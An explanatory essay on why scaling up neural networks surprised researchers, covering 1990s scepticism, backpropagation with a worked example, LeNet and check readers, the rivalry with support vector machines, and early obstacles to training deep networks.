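# Why Scaling Up Neural Networks Surprised the Field: 1990s Doubts, Forecasts from Computing Power, and How Both Fared

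## What was a neural network in the 1990s, and what is the puzzle?

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers now use neural networks to build chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers, and they train the networks by a method that a researcher of 1990 would recognise. In the 1990s, though, most people who knew the method thought it worked too poorly to justify building larger networks. A few forecasters, chiefly the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, looked instead at the falling price of computing and expected machines to match the brain's computing power around the 2020s. Many experts thought it absurd to infer intelligence from computing power.

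In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that when he was a student in the 1990s, neural networks and their training method were already extremely well known, and were known to work only somewhat. He reasoned that if you multiply something that doesn't work by a million, "you just get a million times something that doesn't work". He also remembered Kurzweil's graphs, which compared computing power per dollar with crude estimates for the brains of a mosquito, a mouse and a human. Kurzweil said that intelligence would emerge once the computing power was there, and Aaronson thought this was the stupidest thesis he had ever heard. By 2022 Aaronson had decided that Kurzweil was far closer to right than he and most others had expected.

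This is one man's recollection, and Aaronson's field is quantum computing. He later described the surprise more sharply in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, saying that people in 1999 would have laughed you out of the room for claiming that the ideas behind a machine that converses in English already existed. He allows one exception, a later network design called the transformer, but guesses that it saved only a few years of making networks larger.

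The puzzle is why neural networks gave disappointing results when they were small but succeeded when they were larger, and whether anyone in the 1990s had good reason to expect this.

### Units, layers and parameters

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the 1990s this curve was usually the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any sum to a narrow range such as 0 to 1. Without the curve, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

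A layer is a set of units that process the previous layer's outputs in parallel. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A deep network has several hidden layers, and deep learning means training such networks. A network's parameters are its weights and biases, and its size usually means the number of parameters.

Training a neural network means reducing its error, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the error by repeatedly making small changes to the parameters. It calculates a gradient for each parameter, which is the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a little in the opposite direction. The gradient is hard to calculate for a parameter in the middle of the network, because its effect on the error passes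 through all the later layers. Backpropagation calculates these gradients by starting at the output and working backwards, layer by layer.

### One training step by hand

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and leave out the biases. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, the weights on them w₁ and w₂, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output v. The hidden unit produces h and the network produces y:

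h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

y = v × h

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose one training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the right answer is t = 1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = −0.2 and v = 0.6. In practice, the weights start at random values.

When we run the network forwards, the hidden unit's sum is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the output is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. We measure the error as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, which gives ½ × 0.7² = 0.245.

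Now go backwards. The error changes with the output at the rate y − t = −0.7, so a higher output would mean a lower error. Since y is v times h, the gradient for v is −0.7 × 0.5 = −0.35. In the same way the gradient for h is −0.7 × 0.6 = −0.42. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at zero, so the gradient for the hidden unit's sum is −0.42 × 0.25 = −0.105. Multiplying by each input gives −0.105 for w₁ and −0.21 for w₂. With a step size of 0.5, each weight moves by half its gradient, in the opposite direction:

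| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.4 | −0.105 | 0.4525 |
| w₂ | −0.2 | −0.21 | −0.095 |
| v | 0.6 | −0.35 | 0.775 |

When the network is run forwards again on the same example, the output is about 0.438 and the error about 0.158. That is one step of training, and the rest of training repeats it over many examples and many more weights.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus in an order that saves computation. The brute-force alternative is to nudge each parameter in turn and run the network again to see how the error changes. With 10,000 parameters, that takes 10,000 extra runs for every example. One backward sweep computes all 10,000 gradients with roughly as much computation as two forward runs.

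Control theorists had the idea by the early 1960s (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*), but machine-learning researchers did not generally take it up then. Paul Werbos proposed a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis. Researchers began using it widely only after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with hidden layers could learn interesting things this way.

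### The zip-code reader of 1989

Yann LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and then joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988. There he and his colleagues applied backpropagation to reading handwritten zip codes, a job the US Postal Service wanted done. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that took in a 16-by-16-pixel image of a handwritten digit and had ten outputs, one for each digit. It had about a thousand units and 9,760 parameters. The group trained it on 7,291 digits, going through the set 23 times in three days on a Sun workstation, and then tested it on 2,007 digits not used in training.

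The network got 10 of the training digits wrong, a training error of 0.14%, and 102 of the new ones, a test error of about 5%. Only the test error matters to the post office. Generalisation means performing well on examples not seen in training. A network overfits when it fits the training examples so closely, noise included, that it does worse on new ones. Given enough parameters, training can adjust a network to one writer's odd sevens or the smudge on one envelope, which doesn't help it read new mail.

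LeCun and colleagues describe in their 1998 paper how overfitting usually develops. As training goes on, the training error keeps falling, while the test error reaches a minimum and then rises. The gap between the two errors shrinks with more training examples and widens as the network becomes more flexible. A designer with a few thousand examples therefore had a reason to want a small network.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) at Bell Labs set out to keep the number of free parameters as low as possible without overly reducing what the network could compute. They did this with a convolutional network. Each unit in the first layer takes input from only a 5-by-5-pixel patch of the image, and all units of the same kind apply the same 25 weights, each at its own position. Sharing weights gives the network many connections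 but few parameters. It also lets the network use what it learns across the whole image, since a detector for the end of a stroke, for example, is useful wherever a stroke might end.

The same paper describes a successor to the first zip-code reader, with 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters. The group had cut the earlier design to about a quarter of its parameters. The new network's test error was 3.4% on a mixture of handwritten and printed digits. All of the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so its error rate on those was about 4.6%, a little better than the first network's 5%. The comparison is loose, because the successor was also trained on printed digits. About half of the errors came from digits that an earlier program had cut badly out of the zip code, and another quarter came from wrong labels, so the score understates how well the network read digits. One of the leading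 groups in the field had improved a network by reducing its parameters, which gave people who followed the work closely little reason to think that the obvious next step was a million times more of them.

### The cost of training and the cost of running

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them done per second. The first zip-code network needed about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions to classify one digit, or roughly 130,000 FLOP. At ten digits a second, its running compute (the operations per second needed to use it) was about 1.3 million FLOP/s.

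Its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, was far larger. The network processed a digit 167,693 times over the 23 passes, and each presentation required about three times as many operations as a plain classification because of the backward sweep. The total was about 64 billion FLOP, as much as classifying half a million digits. A laboratory pays for training once, while whoever uses the network pays for running it.

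Times measured a few years later show the same thing. In 1995, *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared several methods on a new, larger collection of digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The methods included three generations of their convolutional network, LeNet. All times are for a Sparc 10 workstation.

| Classifier | Parameters | Test error | Training time | Time per digit |
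|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (no hidden layer) | 4,010 | 8.4% | half a day | 0.001 s |
| Plain network, 300 hidden units | about 123,300 | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.1 s |
| LeNet-1 | about 3,000 | 1.7% | 3 days | 0.015 s |
| LeNet-4 | about 17,000 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 s |
| LeNet-5 | about 60,000 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 s |

The errors are not strictly comparable, because the linear classifier and the plain network worked on images that had already been straightened, and LeNet-5 had extra training images made by distorting the originals. LeNet-5 took nearly three weeks to train and a twenty-fifth of a second to use. LeCun and colleagues remark that training time is almost irrelevant to the customer, but it limited what the researchers could try. Five years earlier, they write, a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several months of training and more data than anyone had,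 so they had not even considered it.

### Bank checks and backgammon

Banks used LeNet-5 to recognise characters in machines that read the amounts on checks. Such a machine first has to find the right field and cut it into characters, and after recognising them it has to choose a reading that makes sense as a sum of money. According to LeCun and colleagues, a machine was worth using once it read half of the checks with less than 1% errors and passed the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business checks, theirs read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system read 68% correctly at the same error rate. The first of the three reasons they give for the improvement is that the recogniser was bigger and had more training data.

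Banks across the United States used the system from June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions of checks a month in one place and millions a day in another, so the scale is uncertain. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that LeCun's technology at one point read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the country. Either way, the system was a much bigger commercial success than the low reputation of neural networks at the time would suggest.

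The decade's other famous success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro at IBM. Its network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. Tesauro had no large collection of expert games to train it on, so he had the program play against itself. After each move, the training procedure shifted the network's estimate for the old position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After about 1.5 million of these games, a version with 80 hidden units lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. This was a surprising result for such a small network. But attempts to repeat it in chess and Go were much less successful, and some people suspected that backgammon suited the method unusually well because the dice force a program to visit a wide range of positions.

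### Where the networks disappointed

Digit images are small and fall into only ten classes. LeCun and others had poor results with larger and more complex images, according to Understanding AI, partly because larger images require many more weights. Connecting every pixel of a 16-by-16 image to 100 hidden units takes 25,600 weights, while doing the same with a 256-by-256 photograph takes 6.5 million. At the time, that was too many to train and, by the reasoning about overfitting, far too many for the number of examples available. Convolution reduces the number of weights, but the computer still has to do the multiplications at every position in the image, and there was no large collection of labelled photographs to train on.

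Speech recordings vary in length, so researchers turned to recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs at the next moment and so retain some information from earlier moments. Backpropagation works on these networks, but it has to go back through every moment of the recording, so training on a long recording is equivalent to training a network with a great many layers. One early attempt at Carnegie Mellon University needed around 10,000 passes through the training data for the simple task of recognising spoken digits, compared with 23 for the zip-code reader.

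Ordinary networks with many layers were disappointing too. In theory, extra layers let a network build complicated features out of simple ones, and two hidden layers often did work better than one. But with more than two, people commonly found that training was very slow or produced a network no better than a shallower one. LeNet-5 had seven layers, but it was a special case because it used shared weights and connected units to small patches of their input.

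LeCun and colleagues also tried making networks bigger, using the 60,000 digits and fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. A network with one hidden layer of 300 units had a test error of 4.7%, and one with 1,000 units had 4.5%. With two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units, the error was 3.05%, and enlarging them to 1,000 and 150 units brought it to 2.95%. The uncertainty in these figures is about 0.1 percentage points, so roughly tripling the parameters had barely reduced the error. A researcher who ran only this test would reasonably have concluded that size was not the problem. The LeNet results from the same laboratory suggested the opposite, since error fell with each larger version, but the design and the training data had changed along with the size.

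Neural networks went out of fashion, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, classifiers with a single best solution and a strong theory behind them.

### Three separate claims

Kurzweil's argument, as Aaronson retells it, treats two forecasts as one, though they need different evidence. The later history of neural networks is relevant to a third forecast.

- The hardware claim is the forecast that computing power equivalent to the brain's would be affordable by a stated date.
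- The sufficiency claim is the forecast that human-level AI would follow soon after the hardware.
- The scaling claim is the view that neural networks trained by gradient descent keep improving as people enlarge them, where scaling means enlarging the network, its training data and its training compute while keeping the method much the same.

A chip designer could accept the hardware claim from price trends alone and still think that a computer as powerful as a brain, without the right program, is just a very fast calculator. The young Aaronson held roughly this position. He objected to what Kurzweil inferred from the graphs and thought crucial insights might be missing. Someone else could have no faith in neural networks and still accept the sufficiency claim, because they think cheap computing lets researchers try so many ideas that one of them will work. The scaling claim includes no date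 and no comparison with the brain. Networks might keep improving with size but level off well short of a human, or the money might run out before they got there.

In 1998, LeCun and colleagues, who were selling check readers, made a cautious version of the scaling claim without forecasting human-level AI. Their paper ends by predicting that recognition systems will rely more and more on learning, and will get better, as training data becomes plentiful, computers get faster and the understanding of learning algorithms improves.

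## What did researchers in the 1990s believe about neural networks, and how widely?

In 1988 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT reissued *Perceptrons* (1969), the book that many people blamed for ending an earlier wave of neural-network research. The book analysed the perceptron, a simple network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s and whose training adjusts only one layer of weights. The new edition added a prologue and an epilogue for readers who had since taken up backpropagation. In the epilogue, Minsky and Papert argued that success on small problems need not carry over to large ones, perhaps the most explicit objection to scaling from that period.

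The problems were small. One of Hinton's main demonstrations of backpropagation was a network that completed statements about family trees, such as who is whose father. He said on the podcast *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026) that he had 112 examples in total and tested the network on eight of them.

The mathematics of the original book shows how a method can work on a small problem and become impractical on a large one. A perceptron, as Minsky and Papert define it, takes a weighted sum of the outputs of many detectors, each of which looks at some of the points in an image, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector looks at every point. They also showed how large the weights must be. If each detector checks whether all the points in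 some set are black, and detectors of the same size share the same weight, then a machine with a fixed gap between its "yes" and "no" totals needs a weight of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n points. That is a manageable 8 for four points, but about 6 × 10⁷⁶ for the 256 pixels of a zip-code digit.

This theorem doesn't cover a network with the right hidden units. Suppose the network has one hidden unit per point, and the first responds when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on. If the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their responses, its output is 1 when the number of black points is odd and 0 when it is even. The weights into the output unit are all 1 or −1, however large the image is. But nothing guarantees that gradient descent will find this arrangement, or do so in a reasonable time. The 1988 objection was therefore a warning, backed by proofs about a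 weaker kind of machine. Only experiments on larger problems could settle whether it applied to backpropagation, and those needed more computing power and data than researchers had.

### An open argument around 1990

Neural networks were fashionable when Minsky and Papert issued this warning. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, told readers of *Daedalus* that they might be astonished at how many contributors to the journal's AI issue had written about connectionism, then the usual name for research on neural networks as models of the mind. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed researchers in the United States about neural networks in the autumn of 1989. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, concluded that neural networks had become an accepted approach to at least some AI problems, and that the debate about their place in the field was still very much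 open.

His evidence includes some blunt scepticism. Tomaso Poggio, a leading researcher in machine vision, joked that a virus infects brain scientists every 20 years, bringing perceptrons in the 1960s and connectionism in the 1980s. He said that neural networks had not solved the big problems of vision or speech and might well fall out of favour as perceptrons had. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that mental abilities come in related clusters. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. They argued that nothing in the design of a neural network ensures this, and they thought the argument had been conclusive for decades. If they were right, the argument would apply to networks of any size.

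Daniel Hillis, who designed a massively parallel computer called the Connection Machine, came closest to addressing the scaling claim. In 1989 he described the idea that a large enough network of artificial neurons would spontaneously begin to think, and he called it seductive because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it. He objected that it gave no guidance on how to build such a system and no insight into why it would work. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, also thought the field lacked the necessary ideas, and he believed existing computers were fast enough.

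Others were far more hopeful. Paul Smolensky, David Rumelhart and their colleagues thought that neural networks would eventually explain reasoning as well as perception, and that the rules and symbols of conventional AI only approximated what the networks did. Andy Clark, a philosopher at Sussex, wanted to use networks for recognising patterns and symbols for step-by-step deduction. Researchers had not reached a consensus. The change of mood that Aaronson remembers from his time as a student came later in the decade, and it had a lot to do with a new competitor.

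### How a support vector machine works

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two kinds of points. If the points lie on a sheet of paper and one straight line separates them, many other lines usually do too. The SVM chooses the line with the widest empty strip around it. The distance from the line to the nearest points is the margin, and those nearest points are the support vectors. They alone fix the line's position, so deleting any other point would not move it. Where the two kinds overlap, the method lets some points fall on the wrong side, and the user sets the penalty for each one.

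A straight line can't separate the classes in some simple problems, such as deciding whether two inputs, each either +1 or −1, are the same or different. No line works here because the four cases sit at the corners of a square, with each class on a pair of opposite corners. This is one of the limitations that *Perceptrons* made famous. Adding a third number, the product of the two inputs, solves the problem. The product is +1 when the inputs are the same and −1 when they differ, so a plane between those two values separates the classes with a margin of 1.

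For images, the equivalent is to add products of pixels, but a 16-by-16 image has about 183 million different products of four pixels. The kernel trick avoids computing them. The calculation needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of examples, which comes from multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results. With suitable scaling, that sum over all 183 million products equals the ordinary pixel-by-pixel sum raised to the fourth power. For each pair of images, the computer therefore does 256 multiplications and 255 additions, then raises the result to the fourth power.

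The problem of finding the widest strip also has a single lowest point, so two people with the same data and settings will get the same classifier. Training a neural network from different random weights will generally produce different networks, and the person training them can't be sure that another attempt wouldn't do better. The designer of a network also has to choose the number of layers, the number of units in each, the step size and when to stop training, while an SVM user mainly chooses a kernel and the penalty for violations.

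There was also a theory that limits how much worse a classifier is likely to do on new examples than on its training examples, depending on the number of training examples and how flexible the classifier is. A classifier with a wide margin counts as relatively inflexible even if it uses millions of features. The theory's foundations go back to a paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis that the Soviet Academy of Sciences published in 1968 (Bottou, 2013, *In hindsight*). Vapnik later moved to Bell Labs, and his paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* presented the theory to neural-network researchers at the 1991 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), using their best-known problem, reading zip codes, as the example.

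Hinton has given much the same reasons for the success of SVMs: they worked well, took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. He has also described them as perceptrons with a clever trick. On this view, researchers had gone back to the kind of machine that Minsky and Papert criticised in 1969, with a way around the limitations that the two had pointed out. An SVM has one layer of adjustable weights on top of features that the kernel fixes in advance, so it can't learn several layers of features, each built from the one below. This would matter only on problems where learned features were much better than fixed ones.

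### The Bell Labs comparison and the bet

Vapnik worked in the same laboratory as the people who built LeNet, and he co-authored the 1995 digit comparison by LeCun and colleagues. Corinna Cortes, who developed SVMs with him, and Larry Jackel, who headed the adaptive systems group, were also co-authors. In that comparison, an SVM had a test error of 1.1%, the same as LeNet-4. It misclassified only about 20 more digits in 10,000 than LeNet-5, which was trained on extra images.

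These results supported both sides. LeNet-5 was ahead, and a bank would reasonably have chosen it. But the LeNet designs drew on years of specialist thought about images, such as the small patches and shared weights, while the SVM used none. The SVM's similarity measure adds up contributions from all the pixels regardless of their order, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would have left its accuracy unchanged but removed LeNet's main advantage. Because the SVM nearly matched LeNet without any design specific to images, it looked like the better method to take to a new problem.

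The people involved don't seem to have thought of themselves as hostile camps. In the joint abstract *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik, Cortes and colleagues wrote that only a few learning algorithms could handle very large numbers of samples and high-dimensional inputs. They discussed neural networks and SVMs together as gradient-based learning methods.

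In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik put their disagreement about the future in writing as a pair of bets. Hinton later showed the document in a lecture on the history of backpropagation. In his paraphrase, Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory, with conditions and bounds, explaining why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that there wouldn't be, with a side bet that he would still win if he was the one who worked it out. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

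No such theory had arrived by 2000, so Vapnik won the first bet. People were still using the networks in 2005, so Jackel won the second. Hinton says both men were wrong about what had held the networks back. He blames computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, rather than the lack of a theory or a hopeless flaw in the networks.

That diagnosis is fair, though a little hard on Vapnik, who was right that explanation would lag behind practice. If Hinton's paraphrase of the first bet is accurate, Jackel and Vapnik were arguing about why big networks worked well on large data sets, and when anyone would know. Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs, apparently didn't dispute that the networks worked.

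### How far was there a consensus?

Most of the evidence for a consensus against neural networks comes from people who backed them and turned out to be right. After sharing the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that "everybody was saying, this is not the right approach". Communications of the ACM, in an article on the 2018 Turing Award he shared with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, quotes him as saying that people thought he was "just completely crazy". He has also said that most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s.

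There are two reasons to be careful with these recollections. Researchers who turned out to be right have little incentive to remember their colleagues as partly persuaded. The recollections also mix up different periods. Hinton's remark about being thought crazy concerns the years after *Perceptrons*, and the article adds that neural networks still didn't look promising when LeCun and Bengio entered graduate school in the 1980s. That may be true of the early 1980s, but by 1988 Papert was explaining to general readers why everyone was suddenly talking about neural networks. Interest in the field slumped twice, with a boom in between, so a quotation about the first slump is poor evidence about the second.

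Mitchell is a better witness in one respect, because he made his name with other methods, starting with programs that learned logical descriptions. He says that the machine-learning community had "kind of scoffed at neural networks for several decades", and that neural networks were very scarce in the field by 2012. He mostly credits probabilistic methods with displacing them. One such method is the Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables such as smoking, lung cancer and an abnormal X-ray depend on one another. He describes the spread of statistics as the theme of the 1990s, so SVMs were only part of the competition. But Mitchell was also speaking in 2026, and "several decades" can't be right if it includes the late 1980s, which he calls the rebirth of neural networks.

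Records from the time are more useful, although they are patchier. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers with "support vector machines" in the title were more likely to be. Reviewers may have been prejudiced, or the best researchers may have moved on and left weaker submissions behind. Either way, a young researcher had reason to choose support vector machines over neural networks. People were still submitting enough papers on neural networks for the organisers to notice a pattern.

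Neural networks were viewed differently outside machine-learning research. Banks used them to read checks, and companies used them to detect credit-card fraud. Psychologists kept using backpropagation to model the mind. Physicists had their own literature on neural networks. The textbook by Hertz, Krogh and Palmer treats networks much as physicists treat magnets and other systems of many interacting parts, and its chapter on multi-layer networks opens with backpropagation. Statisticians tended to be unimpressed, but for a different reason than machine-learning researchers, because they saw a neural network as just one of many nonlinear models, and only a passable one.

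Mitchell's favourite application from the period is a neural network that steered a van. Dean Pomerleau, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, trained it on camera images paired with a human driver's steering. Eventually, the network could steer on a road and similar ones after about five minutes of training on someone's driving there. On its longest trip it steered for almost all of the roughly 100 miles from Pittsburgh to Erie, and with a faster vehicle it reached 55 miles an hour. Someone who knew about this and the check readers couldn't sensibly have denied that neural networks worked.

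Researchers in the 1990s could sensibly have believed that other methods worked better than neural networks, especially if they worked on ordinary statistical problems. Hinton says the data in such problems typically have fewer than 100 dimensions, a lot of noise and a fairly simple structure, so the main danger is mistaking noise for structure. He still recommends an SVM or a similar method for them. Images and speech have many more dimensions and a great deal of structure, and noise isn't the main difficulty. For those tasks, he argues, it is better to let backpropagation work out the features, given enough computation. A researcher in 1998 who compared the two methods on a few hundred medical records could reasonably prefer the SVM, but would have been wrong to assume that the result also held for a million photographs. Minsky and Papert had warned against the same kind of inference from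 small problems to large ones, though their concern was that networks that succeeded on small problems might fail on large ones.

### How such disputes close

Olazaran's work on the earlier dispute helps explain how researchers can go from thinking "something else works better" to thinking "that doesn't work". He starts from the principle that scientists can always, in theory, interpret a result in more than one way. Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons, for example, could have been a reason to give up on neural networks or to look for a way to train more layers. A controversy closes when one side gains enough allies and resources that the other can no longer contest its interpretation of the results. Students then learn the winning approach, later research builds on it, and the original argument comes to look more one-sided than it was.

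Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, applied this to the claim that Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks were a dead end. He argued that this official version owed its authority to the rise of symbolic AI, in which people program computers with explicit rules and symbols, and to its supporters' control over funding and positions. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history. *One AI or Many?* retells the new version as a fairy tale in which neural networks are Snow White and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen, who bring back a pig's heart as proof that she is dead. The false proof represents their book, which showed much less than its readers supposed.

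The second slump fits this pattern only in part. No book or theorem played the role of *Perceptrons* in the 1990s, and students chose SVMs without anyone having to declare neural networks dead. Advantages do seem to have built on themselves, since each new paper and course on SVMs made them easier for the next person to use. But Olazaran holds that a controversy decides which approach counts as technically superior, so technical superiority can't explain the outcome. That seems too strong for the 1990s. The repeatability of SVMs was a real advantage that anyone could check in an afternoon, and it should be part of the explanation.

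His account of rewritten histories is a good reason to be cautious about the current one, in which a few believers held out against a whole field that said neural networks would never work. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers seem to have agreed that SVMs and probabilistic methods were a better use of their time, and "consensus" is a reasonable word for that. The evidence doesn't support a broader consensus that neural networks failed at everything, because too many people were making money from them.

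Few researchers seem to have discussed the scaling claim, so it is harder to say what most of them thought about it. Minsky and Papert did discuss it, and so did Hillis. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument had nothing to do with size, and the case for SVMs rested on comparisons at sizes that were practical at the time. Many researchers may have had no considered opinion about a network a thousand times larger, since nobody could build one.

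## Why did networks with many layers fail to train?

Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher in the 1990s would have had trouble training a network of ten or twenty layers. Extra layers often made a network worse, and researchers had theoretical reasons to expect this. Gradient descent might stop at a poor solution, and the training signal might fade on its way back through the layers. A theorem also seemed to make extra layers unnecessary.

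### Valleys, and a proof that training is hard

The error is like the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the parameters. Gradient descent moves downhill until the ground is flat. For a support vector machine, the landscape is a single bowl, so gradient descent always ends at the bottom. A neural network's landscape has many valleys. Many of them are harmless copies of each other, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the position but not the output. A network with ten hidden units therefore has about 3.6 million equivalent versions of any solution. The worry was about poor local minima, which are valley bottoms where every small step leads up although much lower ground exists elsewhere.

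The worry came from experience with small networks. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall that people mostly worked with such networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that they trained unreliably. Networks with hidden layers got a reputation for being finicky, which helped push the field towards convex methods, which have no poor local minima to get stuck in. LeCun is a co-author, so this is partly a participant's account.

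A proof from 1988 made the difficulty of training look fundamental. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest considered a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each with a yes-or-no threshold like a perceptron's. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make the network classify every training example correctly. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-complete problem, such as the travelling salesman problem, in a reasonable time.

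In their proof, Blum and Rivest convert a puzzle known to be hard into a training set. The puzzle is to divide a collection of items into two sets so that none of several overlapping groups of items falls entirely within one set. They turn each item into a negative example and each group into a positive one. Each hidden unit then has to separate the negative examples of one set from the positive examples. If a whole group falls within one set, the hidden unit that cuts off its members also cuts off the group's positive example, so the network misclassifies it. A few extra examples rule out other ways of fitting the data. Anyone who could always train this network quickly could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

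The theorem concerns the worst case. Whatever training method you choose, some sets of examples will become too hard for it as they get larger, but handwritten zip codes are unlikely to be among them. The post office's tolerance for some errors is a weaker reply to the theorem, which is about getting every example right, because J. Stephen Judd had already shown that getting just two-thirds of them right is hard in the worst case.

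Blum and Rivest's own paper contains a better reply. Their result holds the network fixed, and they point out that a different network, or a different way of encoding the inputs, might make the same examples easy. For example, one variant of their three-unit network is also NP-complete to train, but a perceptron that receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples that the variant can, and there are fast methods for training it. The perceptron is easier to train even though it has many more weights than the three-unit network.

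Later work suggests that training is even harder in the worst case. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that the general training problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any NP-complete problem. Despite this worst-case difficulty, engineers have trained enormous networks.

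### Saddle points

A flat point on the landscape is a local minimum if the ground curves up in every direction. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, the point is a saddle point, and gradient descent can still find a way down. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether the ground curved up or down in each direction. With two parameters, a quarter of the flat points would be local minima. With the 9,760 parameters of the first zip-code reader, about one in 10²⁹³⁸ would be.

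Real landscapes aren't coin tosses, but physicists had found a similar pattern in random functions of many variables. A flat point high up almost always has many directions leading down, and all directions lead up only near the bottom. Poor local minima therefore become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) applied these results to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They found the same pattern in small networks that they had trained on images of 10 by 10 pixels: the higher the error at a flat point, the larger the share of directions that led down.

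They also found that the ground around these points is nearly flat in many directions, so gradient descent slows so much that it appears to have stopped. In one experiment, a network with seven hidden layers had to compress images of digits and reconstruct them. Ordinary gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0, and someone who saw only that could easily have blamed a local minimum. The group then switched to a method designed to escape saddle points, which reduced the same network's error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69.

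To test the effect of size, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on images of digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Each network started from different random weights. The small networks often got stuck in poor minima. As the networks grew, their results became more alike, even after the researchers adjusted for the larger networks' lower errors. Finding the lowest training error also mattered less, as the correlation between training error and test error fell from 0.76 in the smallest networks to 0.41 in the largest.

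The largest of these networks had about 55,000 weights, slightly fewer than LeNet-5. The fully connected networks in the Bell Labs comparison had 300 or more hidden units, so they were probably already too large to have the problem. The reputation for unreliability was fair for the networks of 1988, but it persisted after those networks were no longer in use.

These results have limits. Choromanska and colleagues treat a network's error as equivalent to the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. To derive this, they assume that the inputs arriving along different paths through the network are independent, although in a real network the same pixel feeds many paths. They call their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call them very strong.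 According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent studies use spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent, without trying to derive their link to neural networks. The experiments on network size used networks with a single hidden layer and tiny images.

Dauphin and colleagues may also have overestimated the new obstacle. In their tests, ordinary gradient descent fell further behind their own method as the networks grew, but engineers have since trained far larger networks with fairly ordinary versions of gradient descent. The best evidence against the old worry is still the practical finding that large networks trained from different random starts perform about equally well. Choromanska and colleagues report that several researchers had noticed this before there was a theory to explain it.

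### A signal that shrinks at every layer

None of this explains why extra layers in particular did harm. The main reason is that backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid's slope at each layer of sigmoid units, and that slope is never more than a quarter. The slope is σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)), and two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most ½ × ½. In the worked example, the slope at the hidden unit was exactly a quarter, so it shrank the gradient as little as a sigmoid's slope can.

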